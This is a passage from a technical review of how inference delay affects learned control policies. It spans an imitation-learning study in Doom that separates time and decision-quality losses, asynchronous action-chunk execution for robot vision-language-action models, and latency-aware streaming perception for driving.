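The teacher's accuracy therefore fell in steps, from 99.5% at 0, 10 and 20 ms to 87.8% at 30 and 50 ms, 44.4% at 100 ms and zero at 500 ms.

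The learned model usually decides well within a tick, so tick conversion gives it almost no delay and predicts almost no loss. The model hit 98.6% of its shots under tick conversion but 83.8% in the same 18 games with the clock running, a difference of 14.8 points. The team had decided before the test that a difference of 10 points or more would rule out using tick conversion to support claims about real-time performance. Rounding to the nearest tick would not have helped, because the model's median decision time of 2.14 ms rounds to zero.

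The rule leaves out several sources of delay. A decision that takes 16 ms and begins 20 ms into a tick ends in the next tick. The operating system may also pause the program between decisions. The game engine adds delay too. The team reconstructed the engine's timing and found that an action takes effect one tick after the next observation. Even a player that never skips a tick therefore has an action age of two ticks, or 57 ms. This includes T0, whose decisions have no server delay. This delay probably explains why the script hits 95.5% of its shots with the clock running and 99.5% under tick conversion, although the two figures come from different sets of games.

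The 14.8 points reflect both delay and decision quality. Under tick conversion, the model came within about a point of the teacher's accuracy. With the clock running on the Windows computer, it was 6 to 9 points behind a teacher that waited about as long as it did. Tick conversion had also hidden most of the quality component, because the model rarely got into the situations in which it chooses badly.

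### When the delays do not match

The difference between S and D measures decision quality only if both face the same delays. Both wait for the same server, but at different moments in different games. Shin and colleagues therefore have to assume that the delays do not depend on the actions chosen, so that the same ticks would be skipped whichever player was in control. If the model tended to turn towards crowds, and crowded scenes took longer to process, its bad turns would cause delays, and part of the loss would be due to both delay and decision quality.

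If the assumption holds but the delays happen to differ between runs, the split is biased:

measured quality = true quality + (teacher's score with S's delays − teacher's score with D's delays)

The time component contains the same error with the opposite sign, so the total gap is right even when the split is wrong. This makes the error easy to miss.

As a check, the team compared the shares of ticks that S and D skipped. In two of the first five pairs of runs, the ratio of these shares fell outside the range the team had set in advance. This matters because, across 450 games, accuracy fell by about 6.1 points for every additional 10% of ticks skipped. In one later run, S skipped 7.4% of ticks and a retrained version of the model skipped 15.7%. That 8.3-point difference accounts for about 5 points of accuracy, and correcting for it reduces the run's apparent quality component from 7.0 points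 to 1.9. The correction is only rough, because a player can influence how many ticks it skips.

Equal shares do not guarantee equal delays either, since ten skipped ticks in a row can do more harm than ten scattered ones. The team built an emulator that reproduces the live game's timing and can give every player exactly the same schedule of delays. With schedules recorded on the Windows computer, the quality component was 7.1 points when the schedules were identical and 4.4 when only the shares were similar. This suggests that the original estimate of the loss due to time was too high. But the comparison covers only 29 games, and the intervals overlap widely.

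A further experiment removed the problem by imposing one schedule on all the players that had to wait. It ran on the Linux computer, which adds almost no delay, and copied the gaps between observations that D had produced on the Windows computer. After each decision, the player waited until the set number of ticks had passed. The actual gap matched the planned one in 99.9% of decisions. Over 100 new games, the time component was 9.8 points (interval 8.5 to 11.2) and the quality component was 5.8 points (interval 4.0 to 7.5).

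The 5.8 points are the most trustworthy estimate of the quality component because the delays here did not depend on what the players did. The 9.8 points are the loss caused by the imposed schedule and do not measure the effect of the Linux computer's own timing. When the team repeated the whole study, 498 of 500 games came out exactly the same, so live play can be repeatable if the evaluator controls the delays.

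An imposed schedule shares a weakness with the fixed delays of *System1-Arena*, because its long delays occur regardless of what is happening in the current game. This probably matters little for D, because D is a small network that does much the same computation each time.

### Errors on states the teacher never reaches

D learned from games that the teacher played. On states from such games, it chooses the teacher's action 98.4% of the time. On states from its own games, it does so only 88.8% of the time, so its error rate is seven times as high. (Both figures leave out decisions with no enemy in view or no ammunition left, when the choice hardly matters.)

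The likely reason is covariate shift, a difference between the situations a model meets in use and those in its training data. A wrong turn leaves the player facing a direction that the teacher would not have faced. The model has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to choose wrongly again. About half of the state descriptions that D met with an enemy in view and ammunition left were absent from its training data, compared with 8% for fresh games played by the teacher. Most of D's errors were wrong turns. D turned left in about a fifth of the cases where the teacher would have turned right. Its decisions to fire or step sideways were almost always correct.

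Ross, Gordon and Bagnell worked out how fast such errors can grow in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Suppose a model errs with probability ε on the expert's states and a task has T steps. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the model then errs at every later step, for up to T mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach about T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the model stayed in the expert's states.

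Their remedy is called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model plays, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The team adds these examples to the old ones, retrains the model and repeats the process. After several rounds, the training data include the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost then grows in proportion to uTε, apart from a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error on states that the models reached. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows with T instead of T². *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents built on language models.

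Delay could add to covariate shift, because a held action also carries the player into unfamiliar states. In Doom this cannot be the main cause, since the quality component was about the same size on the Linux computer, where almost no ticks were skipped. In robotics it seems to matter more. *DelayOPSD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions that a robot-arm policy chose from an old observation and from a current one. On states from demonstrations, a delay of ten control steps hardly changed the actions. On states from the policy's own delayed runs, the squared difference was 9 times as large in successful runs and 73 times as large in failed ones.

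Shin and colleagues ran two rounds of DAgger, which added 92,725 decisions from the model's own games. They then compared the retrained model with D and with S.

| Test | Quality component of D | Gain from retraining | Quality component left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 18 games | 8.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Windows, 56 new games | 6.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Linux, imposed schedule, 100 games | 5.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

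The retrained model improved in every test, but the team classes the result as only a partial success under its preregistered criteria, which it set before collecting the data. Partial success required a gain whose interval excludes zero and a remaining quality component smaller than the time component. Strong success also required the remaining quality component to be below 2 points and clearly smaller than the time component, and it never met both conditions. In the first test, the gain was also not statistically secure when the team treated whole runs as the unit. In two of the five runs, the models skipped far more than S did, which probably exaggerated the benefit. In the other three, the gains were 4.9, 1.5 and −0.1 points.

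More data alone does not explain the gain. The team trained another copy on 92,725 extra decisions from games played by the teacher, and it hit 77.2% of its shots, compared with 84.8% for the model retrained on its own games. D may also have been undertrained to begin with. After the first round of retraining, the model reproduced only 74% of its new training examples, which suggests it had not fully learned them.

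The paper also gives a limit on the quality component:

quality component ≤ H × ε × Δ

Here H is the number of ticks in a game, and ε is the share of ticks in the model's own games on which its decision differs from the teacher's. Δ is the largest loss that one such difference can cause if the teacher plays on from there. Skipped ticks add nothing to ε, because every player has to repeat its previous action on them.

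The limit shows which error rate matters, but it is far too loose to predict a score. In the study with the imposed schedule, D differed from the teacher in 22.7% of its decisions, or more than 200 times in a game of roughly 1,100 ticks. If each wrong action could lose one hit, the limit would be over 200 lost hits per game, yet D fires only about 24 shots. Most wrong actions evidently do little harm, perhaps because the player corrects them a tick later. Retraining reduced the share of differing decisions to 14.9%. Across individual games, the share correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy (0.24 for D).

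### Why the order of subtraction can matter

T0, S and D cover three of the four combinations in a two-by-two design with two policies and two delay conditions. The missing combination, the model without the delay, would show whether delay harms the model as much as it harms the teacher. If it does, the effects of delay and decision quality add up. Otherwise they interact, and how much of the total difference is attributed to each depends on which difference the evaluator takes first.

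One example with heavy skipping comes from the emulator. The table shows how many points of hit accuracy are lost relative to a teacher that skips no ticks. The model is the version retrained with DAgger.

| | No ticks skipped | 19.9% of ticks skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | 9.2 |
| Retrained model | 7.1 | 11.3 |

The total loss is 11.3 points. If the evaluator delays the teacher first and then swaps in the model, as in the identity above, time accounts for 9.2 points and quality for 2.1. If the evaluator swaps in the model first and then adds the delay, time accounts for 4.2 points and quality for 7.1. Both calculations are correct, and the 5.0-point difference between them is the interaction between time and quality, which belongs to neither component alone. Averaging the two orders gives 6.7 points for time and 4.6 for quality, but these averages do not predict how much either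 remedy would achieve by itself.

We should expect interactions like this in a shooting game. If a bad decision would already make a shot miss, a delay can't add another miss. Players also make no choices on skipped ticks, so a better policy has fewer chances to outperform a worse one. Shin and colleagues found an extreme case in a simulated conveyor belt, where delays beyond a deadline eliminated the difference between teacher and model.

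A developer would gain more from improving the model after removing the delay. With 19.9% of ticks skipped, replacing the model with a perfect imitation of the teacher would gain only 2.1 points. Removing the delay first would gain 4.2 points, and the same replacement would then gain another 7.1. A small quality component measured under long delays therefore doesn't show that the model decides well.

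The interaction seems small at the level of skipping in the main experiment. Almost no ticks were skipped on Linux, so the results from there can substitute for the missing combination. Between the two computers, D lost 7.0 points and the waiting teacher lost about 6.3. The difference of 0.7 points is well within the uncertainty, so the order of subtraction hardly matters for delays of this size. This comparison is rougher than the one in the emulator because the two computers may differ in other ways that affect play.

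### Limits of the evidence

The results come from two scenes of one game and the conveyor simulator, with scripted teachers, one family of small models and two computers. In the second Doom scene, the player earns points by advancing along a corridor, and the split between time and quality is different. The teacher runs forward and never shoots, which the team knows to be a poor strategy. On the Linux computer, the learned model scored 4.6 points more than its teacher, so the quality component was negative, and retraining on the teacher's choices did not help. On the Windows computer, S scored 12.1 points more than T0, although the interval just includes zero. Waiting probably helped because the held action was usually a step forward, which kept earning points. A time component near zero can therefore result from a held action that happens to earn points, as well as from a fast system.

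Random variation is large compared with the effects. The same model in the same 18 games hit 80.0% of its shots in one session and 83.8% in another, a difference about as big as the gain from retraining. The sample of games is also small. Doom takes a starting number, or seed, for each game, but different seeds often produced identical games on the Windows computer, so the main study's 30 seeds gave only 18 distinct games. The team was right to base its intervals on distinct games, but 18 is still few.

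Two of the four authors, Shin and Lee, are affiliated with the Myeongseongsimjae AX Institute, which developed the learned model. The paper declares this interest, and it judges the model's retraining less favourably than the results would have allowed. It also lists all 28 of its studies, including those that failed their own checks. However, the team withdrew one of them, a study of 1,500 games, because of a third party's terms of service, although it had committed to publishing the results whatever they were. Outsiders cannot yet check the other studies, because the team will release its data and scripts publicly only when the paper is formally published.

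The method also depends on having a teacher that can act almost instantly. A script can do this in Doom because the program gives it exact positions. No such teacher exists for driving in city traffic, and human drivers have their own reaction times. Without a teacher, an evaluator can still add several different delays to one model and measure how its performance falls, or compare two models under the same imposed schedule. These tests give information about timing but don't show how far a model is from good driving.

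Even with an ideal teacher, the time component can exceed the loss that a delay makes unavoidable, because S uses a script written for immediate action and makes no allowance for its wait. Shin and colleagues point out that a policy that anticipates its own delay could beat S, for instance by ending each turn a little early. Part of what the experiment counts as time would then belong to the quality component.

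The robot-arm experiments of Kim and colleagues suggest that this part can be large. In simulated tasks, their policy succeeded 83.4% of the time when the simulation paused while the policy computed, and 70.4% of the time with a delay of ten control steps. The policy was the same in both conditions, so the subtraction used in Doom would attribute the whole 13.0-point drop to delay. Retraining the policy on states from its own delayed runs raised its success rate at the same delay to 78.7%, recovering 8.3 of the 13.0 points without faster hardware. Retraining with the same method on states from demonstrations recovered none of the drop.

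## Robot arms that keep moving while the model computes

Kim and colleagues also tested their method on a physical robot, where retraining a policy on states from its own delayed runs raised the success rate from 46% to 62%. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. VLAs are large, and the widely used π0 has about three billion parameters. A robot arm often needs a new command every 20 ms, but a model this large usually takes longer than that to compute its output.

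Most VLAs therefore predict an action chunk, a series of future actions computed at once. π0.5, the successor to π0, predicts 50 actions, enough for one second at 50 commands a second. The robot usually carries out only part of a chunk before switching to the next.

Actions from the same chunk have different action ages. Suppose a chunk arrives six control steps after the observation and the robot then carries out 25 of its actions. The first has an action age of about 120 ms and the last about 600 ms, although the response latency is the same for both. If the robot uses more of each chunk, the model computes less often, but the robot reacts more slowly.

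### Delay in control steps, and where the model runs

Robotics papers usually give the delay as a number of control steps, d:

d = whole part of (inference time / control period)

At 50 Hz, the control period is 20 ms. An inference time of 52.6 ms is 2.63 periods, so d is 2, and 273.4 ms is 13.67 periods, so d is 13. The inference time normally includes network delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines it as the time from the observation until the chunk is in the control queue, so it is a response latency.

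Rounding down discards up to one step, as tick conversion did in Doom, but the error matters less when the delay spans many steps. Papers also differ in how they count steps. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) add one to the result, so 52.6 ms counts as three steps.

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) estimated the two inference times above for π0 in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* For each operation in the model, their software calculates the time the processor needs for the arithmetic and the time the memory needs to deliver the data, and takes the longer of the two. It then adds up these times, along with the time for any network transfers. Agouzoul (2026) converts the estimates into control steps in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*.

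| Where π0 runs | Estimated latency | Steps at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre processor, no network | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| Data-centre processor nearby, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Fast cloud, wired connection | 23.4 ms | 1 |
| Desktop graphics card (RTX 4090), no network | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Robot's own computer (Jetson Thor) | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Data-centre processor nearby, over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Slow cloud, over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

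On these estimates, a distant but powerful processor is faster than the robot's own computer over a good connection and much slower over a poor one. The estimates are optimistic because they assume every operation runs at the hardware's peak speed. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 246.0 ms for π0 on the Jetson Thor, which is 12 steps rather than the estimated 2. An older onboard computer, the Orin, took 920.6 ms. The RTX 4090 took 102.3 ms, whereas Jiang and colleagues cite an actual time of 36.8 ms on the same card with specially tuned software. Software probably explains much of this gap, though the test settings may also have differed.

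The measured times strengthen the case for a server near the robot, as long as the connection holds, but a nearby server does not remove the delay. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) ran π0.5 on an RTX 4090 in the same building as the robots, over a wired network. The total delay for a mobile robot averaged 139 ms, including 97 ms for the model, 21 ms for the network and 11 ms for resizing the camera images.

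### Pausing or moving during inference

The simplest way to run a slow model is to stop the robot while the model computes, which engineers call synchronous execution. The arm holds its position, so the observation stays correct unless something else moves. In the trials by Black and colleagues, the robot moved for 500 ms and then paused for roughly 90 ms, or about 15% of the time. With another 200 ms of latency, it would stand still for about 37% of the time. The pauses also change the robot's motion, which takes it into states that its training demonstrations did not contain. Walking and balancing robots cannot pause at all, because they fall over if they stop correcting their movements.

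In asynchronous execution, the robot carries out the rest of its current chunk while the model computes the next one. Agouzoul identifies three faults in the naive version, which switches to each new chunk as soon as it arrives:

- **Stale observation.** A chunk that arrives d steps late rests on an observation that is d steps old. Its first d actions are for moments that have already passed, so the robot skips them.
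- **Jumps between chunks.** The old chunk may lead the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching between them halfway demands a sudden, violent acceleration. Averaging the two plans is no solution, since the average may lead straight into the obstacle.
- **Committed actions.** Until the next chunk is ready, the robot follows the current one, even if the object has slipped out of its gripper.

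Moving during inference also creates a hard deadline, because the next chunk has to arrive before the current one runs out. If inference takes d steps, the robot skips the first d actions of each chunk and needs at least d more to cover the next inference. With chunks of 50 actions, d cannot exceed 25 steps, or half a second at 50 Hz. An Orin that takes 920.6 ms would miss this deadline every time.

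### Four remedies

Agouzoul compares four ways to reduce these faults.

Black and colleagues use inpainting to make each new chunk continue the old one. Many VLAs produce a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in a few steps. During this refinement, the software fixes the first d actions to those the robot is about to carry out. It also pulls the following actions towards the old plan, with a weight that falls to zero further into the future. The method needs no retraining, but on their hardware it raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms, which adds to the delay.

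Developers can also simulate the delay during training. For each example, the software picks a random delay, gives the model the correct actions for that period and trains it to predict only the actions that follow. The trained model then continues from the actions already in the queue and takes no longer to run.

A third method, from Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, predicts where the robot will be when the new chunk takes effect:

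predicted position = current position + sum of the movements still in the queue

The model receives this predicted position together with the old camera image. This corrects for the robot's own movement but not for a ball or a hand that moves in the meantime. Tang and colleagues report that reaction latencies are up to 17.4 times shorter than when the robot pauses, and that the robot can play ping-pong.

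The last remedy adds a small second network that runs at every control step. It uses the latest observation to slightly adjust the action the large model planned. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, Agouzoul measured 7 ms for this corrector and 405 ms for SmolVLA, a comparatively small VLA. Only this remedy lets the robot respond to events in the middle of a chunk.

### Results in two simulated suites

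Agouzoul tested all four in the same software, on Kinetix and LIBERO. Kinetix is a set of two-dimensional physics tasks with fast motion, such as throwing and catching. The Kinetix tests used a very small policy, with 2,048 runs per setting in each of ten environments. LIBERO has 40 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. The LIBERO tests used the SmolVLA policy, with ten runs per task, or 400 per setting.

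In Kinetix, with chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, the naive version solved fewer than 40% of tasks, while the corrector solved more than 90%. Training with simulated delay did better than inpainting at all but the shortest delays. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, inpainting barely improved on the naive version.

The LIBERO results look different. All values in the table are approximate.

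| Method (longest delay in training) | Success with no delay | Success at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 61% | 10–12% |
| Inpainting | 75% | 20% |
| Simulated delay (4 steps) | 57% | 33% |
| Simulated delay (8 steps) | 60% | 25% |
| Predicted position (4 steps) | 57–61% | 49% |
| Predicted position (8 steps) | 57–61% | 55% |
| Predicted position (16 steps) | 57–61% | 56% |
| Corrector | 70% | 58% |

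A delay of 20 steps is realistic for SmolVLA, which needed 405 ms on the RTX 3090, or about 20 steps at 50 Hz. Inpainting performed best at delays of up to two steps, and the corrector performed best from four steps onwards. The success rate of simulated delay, which had been stable in Kinetix, fell by about half. Agouzoul suggests that LIBERO's longer chunks of 50 actions put both inpainting and simulated delay at a disadvantage.

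In LIBERO, the robot's state consists of positions and its actions are velocities, so the software cannot predict the future state by simply adding the actions to the current one. Agouzoul followed the original developers' code and instead gave the model the true future state, which no real robot could know. The nearly constant 55% for the predicted position is therefore an upper limit. A similar shortcut in Kinetix made little difference, which is mildly reassuring, but the two suites have little in common.

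Inpainting's 75% with no delay is also odd, because inpainting uses the same trained model as the naive version and has nothing to freeze at zero delay. The appendix lists 10 actions per chunk for inpainting, whereas the main comparison uses 50. If the appendix setting applied, more frequent observations could explain the extra 14 points. The corrector has a related advantage, because it compensates for old observations as well as inference delay. When the robot carries out all 50 actions of a chunk, the last one is based on an observation 49 steps old even if inference takes no time.

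With 400 runs per setting, differences of less than about 7 points could be chance. The naive version lost far more than that, dropping 50 points with a 20-step delay. Much of that loss was avoidable, since the same model lost only 12 points when a corrector was added. The tests used a constant delay, so they did not measure the effect of jitter.

### Jerk, oscillation and energy

A success rate doesn't distinguish a smooth movement from a violent one if both put the object in the right place. *LIBERO-LQ*, an anonymously published extension of LIBERO, keeps the simulation running during inference and measures how the arm moves. Its measures include jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), small oscillations of the gripper, the length of its path, the total rotation of the joints and the energy used.

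According to its project page, longer delays cause stop-and-go motion and oscillations even when success rates stay similar. The page also reports that policies with similar success rates can differ significantly in energy use, and that moving during inference produces less jerk than pausing. It gives no numbers for these claims, so readers cannot tell how large the effects are or how many runs support them. The measures are well chosen, since a jerking arm can complete its task and still damage what it holds or injure someone nearby.

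### Adding delay to real robots

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on two-armed robots with added delays of 0, 100 and 200 ms, which made total delays of about 6, 11 and 16 steps. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. They ran each method ten times per task at each delay it could handle, for a total of 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. The main score was throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

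Inpainting showed no loss of throughput at any of the three delays. Pausing got steadily worse, as expected, since each pause got longer. Two versions that moved during inference and averaged overlapping chunks could not run with 100 ms or more of added delay, because the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop, an automatic halt that prevents damage or injury. This is the clearest physical evidence here that delay can make a robot unsafe as well as slow. It also shows that moving during inference is not always smoother than pausing.

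Inpainting's advantage over pausing was statistically significant at the two longer delays. The robot completed tasks faster with inpainting even after the team subtracted the time spent pausing, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. The difference in final score was large for the candle task, which was the most delicate and the only one that allowed no second attempt.

These results do not show that 300 ms of delay is harmless, because shirts, cables and candles stay where they are until the robot touches them, so an old observation is usually still correct. Riemer and colleagues would call this environment highly predictable. In Agouzoul's tests on the much less predictable Kinetix tasks, inpainting succeeded much less often at long delays.

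### Measuring the time to success

Throughput combines speed and success in one number, and another way of combining them may produce a different ranking. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) therefore records the whole distribution of times. The robot moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and F(t) is the share of operations it completes within t seconds. An item lost beyond recovery counts as taking infinitely long, so the curve levels off below 100%, and the gap is the rate of such failures.

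The main score compares a policy with a person who operates the same robot by remote control:

score = average time of the person / average time of the policy

Both averages count any operation longer than 240 s, including a permanent failure, as 240 s.

Suppose policy A completes 80% of operations in 20 s and ruins the rest, while policy B completes all of them in 60 s. With a limit of 30 s, A succeeds 80% of the time and B never does. The average times are 64 s for A and 60 s for B, so B is slightly better on that measure. A robot sorting cheap parts might do better with A, while one handling medicine should use B.

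This kind of reversal occurred in the real data, where ACT came third of the four policies on the main score but first on the probability of beating the human operator's time. The best policy was about seven times slower than the person, but that figure includes 240 s for each permanent failure, so the robot did not necessarily move at a seventh of human speed. The top two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, were too close to rank with up to 30 trials per object.

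Arkhangelskiy's method measures overall performance more fairly than a success rate with an arbitrary time limit. But it cannot separate timing from decision quality, because long inference, hesitant movements and repeated attempts at a grasp all lengthen the same measured time. To separate them, an evaluator would have to repeat the test with added delay, as Black and colleagues did.

### Reinforcement learning with the delay included

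When a robot moves during inference, what happens next also depends on the actions still in the queue, so standard reinforcement learning can fail. Ramstedt and Pal handled a one-step delay by including the pending action in the state.

In *Learning to Act While Waiting*, Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to action chunks. They leave the VLA unchanged and train a small policy to choose the random numbers from which the VLA generates each chunk. The small policy receives the observation from the start of inference, the queued actions and a newer observation. It can use the newer observation because the VLA doesn't need the random numbers until it has processed the images and instruction and starts to generate movements. On the team's real robot, the inference delay was ten steps at 60 Hz, or 167 ms, and the newer observation was 117 ms old when the chunk took effect.

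The three real tasks were fitting a power connector, putting a shoe into a narrow bag and positioning a bag with both arms. The success rate rose from about 40% to nearly 100% within 100 to 125 training attempts. Without the additional inputs, the same learning method had difficulty reaching 80% on two of the tasks, whether the robot paused or kept moving. The queued actions alone were enough for the connector and the shoe, but positioning the bag also required the newer observation. Each success rate is averaged over the last ten training attempts, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 75%.

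Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the delay can cost:

loss from delay ≤ ω / (1 − γ^(k − d))

Here k is the length of a chunk, d is the delay in steps, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The term ω is the most that an ideal policy can lose by choosing one chunk d steps early. It is zero in a fully predictable environment, as in the bound by Riemer and colleagues. With γ = 0.999, chunks of 50 actions and a delay of ten steps, the limit on the total loss is about 25 times ω. Small losses per decision could therefore add up to a large total, and nobody has measured ω for a real task.

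Dong and colleagues combine a slow model with a fast one. While the robot moves, the VLA generates several candidate chunks. Just before the robot needs one, a small network adjusts each candidate to the latest observation, and a learned scoring function selects the best. All the tasks involved fast motion, such as balancing a ball and kicking in table football. With at most ten minutes of robot data per task, the average success rate rose from 42% to 97%, or 29 out of 30 trials.

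In Kinetix, the delayed policy scored highest in all ten environments, even against methods that had no delay. Since delay cannot have helped it, the training must have improved its choices enough to outweigh the delay. The rise from 42% to 97% likewise reflects both better choices and fresher information, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

Using current observations does not guarantee better performance. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a policy that corrected every action from the current observation did worse than their own method, which used older observations. The team allowed that policy only small corrections, which may have limited its performance.

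### Decision quality at a particular delay

Even when policies are trained for their own delay, an evaluator can compare the quality of their decisions by imposing the same delay on each. But a policy's decision quality may vary with the delay. In Kinetix with 30-action chunks, Agouzoul trained one version of the predicted-position method for delays of up to 4 steps and another for delays of up to 15. The version trained for longer delays did better at delays of six steps or more but nearly 10 points worse at short delays, so neither version makes better decisions in general.

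The subtraction that separated the time and quality components in Doom is harder to apply to these policies. Shin and colleagues could remove the delay because their script worked the same way without it. Zhu and colleagues' policy takes a list of queued actions as input, and without a delay there is no queue. An evaluator would have to fill this input with values that did not appear in the policy's training data, and a low score might then be due to the unfamiliar input. Dong and colleagues' system has one delay for the large model and another for the small network, so the result would depend on which delay the evaluator removed.

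A faster computer may also help less than its speed suggests. In LIBERO, the predicted-position version trained for delays of up to four steps did best at four steps, scoring about 63%, although the difference from its score without delay could be chance. A developer who installs faster hardware may have to retrain the policy to benefit from it, and should repeat the safety tests even though every delay is shorter. The simulated-delay method was less sensitive to the training range in Kinetix, where policies trained for up to 4, 8 or 15 steps performed almost identically across the whole range of delays.

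## Driving software tested with its computation time counted

A car in traffic cannot stop and wait for its model the way a robot arm can. Developers nevertheless test most driving software without counting its computing time. They score it on recorded images, one at a time, or run it in a simulator that waits for each command. Some researchers have counted the computing time, at first only for the perception software that locates other road users and later for complete driving systems.

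### Comparing a detector's output with the present scene

An object detector draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in an image. The usual offline test compares these boxes with the objects in the same image, but on the road the objects have moved by the time the detector finishes. To account for this delay, the benchmark in *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) compares the detector's latest finished result with where the objects are each time a new camera frame arrives. Streaming accuracy is the ordinary accuracy score calculated from these comparisons.

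Suppose a camera captures a frame every 100 ms and a detector takes 140 ms to process each one. Each time the detector finishes, it starts on the latest frame available.

| Time of comparison | Frame behind the newest finished result | Age of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | taken at 0 ms | 200 ms |
| 300 ms | taken at 100 ms | 200 ms |
| 400 ms | taken at 100 ms | 300 ms |
| 500 ms | taken at 200 ms | 300 ms |
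| 600 ms | taken at 400 ms | 200 ms |

The detector takes 140 ms, but its results are 200 to 300 ms old at each comparison. In that time, a car crossing at 10 m/s moves 2 to 3 m, while a parked car stays inside its box.

This detector would do better if it sometimes waited for a newer frame. At 280 ms, it starts on the frame from 200 ms, which is already 80 ms old. If it waited 20 ms for the next frame, it would finish at 440 ms, and the result available at 500 ms would be 200 ms old instead of 300 ms. Li, Wang and Ramanan turned this into a general rule for when to wait.

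They ran detectors on a single graphics card and tested them on 24 videos of city streets, recorded at 30 frames a second. They measured accuracy by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Computing time per frame | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate detector, offline | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Most accurate detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0 |
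| Medium detector, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium detector with the waiting rule | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, with larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The most accurate detector lost more than 80% of its score when its computation time was counted. The fast one finished within the 33 ms between frames but scored no higher, because it worked with heavily reduced images and missed almost all small and medium-sized objects. A slower detector became the better choice once the software forecast each object's current position, by estimating its velocity from earlier boxes and moving its box accordingly. This forecasting made up for part of the slower detector's longer delay, so how long a detector can take depends on the software around it.

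Only the fall from 38.0 to 6.2 isolates the effect of delay, because the later rows use a different detector. Even when the team simulated an unlimited number of graphics processors, the best streaming score was 20.3. All these figures depend on the hardware and would be higher with a faster card.

Because the videos are recordings, the loss from delay is easy to isolate, as in the replayed streams of Lin and Wang, but the score does not measure whether a car using the detector would have crashed.

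### Faster detectors, changing scenes and slower computers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *StreamYOLO*, object that modern detectors no longer require a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Newer detectors are accurate and still finish within 33 ms, so the benchmark always compares their results with the next frame. Within that limit, a detector's speed doesn't affect its score. The results are still one frame behind, and the resulting error grows with the speed of the car and disappears when the car stands still. The team trained a detector to predict the boxes of the next frame, which raised streaming accuracy by 4.7%.

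They are right about the benchmark but only partly right about driving. The benchmark treats a detector that takes 5 ms the same as one that takes 30 ms, although the faster one delivers its result to the planning software 25 ms earlier. Counting whole ticks hid delays in Doom in the same way. The objection also depends on a particular camera and computer. Yang and colleagues themselves halved the image resolution to stay within the frame interval, and a weaker computer in a car would bring the trade-off back.

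Where there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy, the best compromise changes from one second to the next. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (Sela, Gog and colleagues, 2022) tested 18 configurations of an object detection and tracking system on one-second clips of driving video. Large, slow models did best when the scene was hard to see but barely moving, such as a junction full of standing cars in sun glare, while small, fast models did best when the car was turning and everything in view shifted quickly. On videos from the robotaxi company Waymo, the best fixed configuration had a streaming score of 25.1, and choosing the best one for each second raised the score to 31.2.

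The 31.2 is an upper limit because reaching it requires knowing the scores in advance, and picking the highest of 18 noisy scores inflates it somewhat. The team's software, which chooses a configuration using features such as the speed of nearby objects and the time of day, improved on the fixed configuration by 7.4%, or about 1.9 of the 6.1 points.

Sela and colleagues also divided the score into parts that resemble the quality and time components:

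streaming score = offline score − loss during computation

They then asked how much a method that chooses a configuration for each scene would gain from knowing each part for that scene. Knowing how the configurations differ in offline score added 1.8 points, knowing how they differ in the loss added 2.7, and knowing both added 6.1, which is 1.6 more than the two separate gains combined. Delay and accuracy therefore interact here too, even though the system's output cannot influence the recording.

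*Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended streaming evaluation to software that uses several cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. Most such software also uses earlier frames. If computing time varies, the frames the model processes are unevenly spaced in time, unlike those it was trained on, so it misjudges movement as well as reporting it late.

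In their tests, the ranking of two models, BEVFormer and BEVDet, depended on the computer. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, BEVFormer scored 0.310 and BEVDet 0.289. On the much weaker GTX 1060, BEVFormer processed only one frame about every three seconds and scored 0.074, against 0.254 for BEVDet. Peng and colleagues built a model that adjusts old information to the actual interval and predicts where each object is going. It kept about 80% of its offline performance on the Orin onboard computer.

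### Advancing the simulator while the model computes

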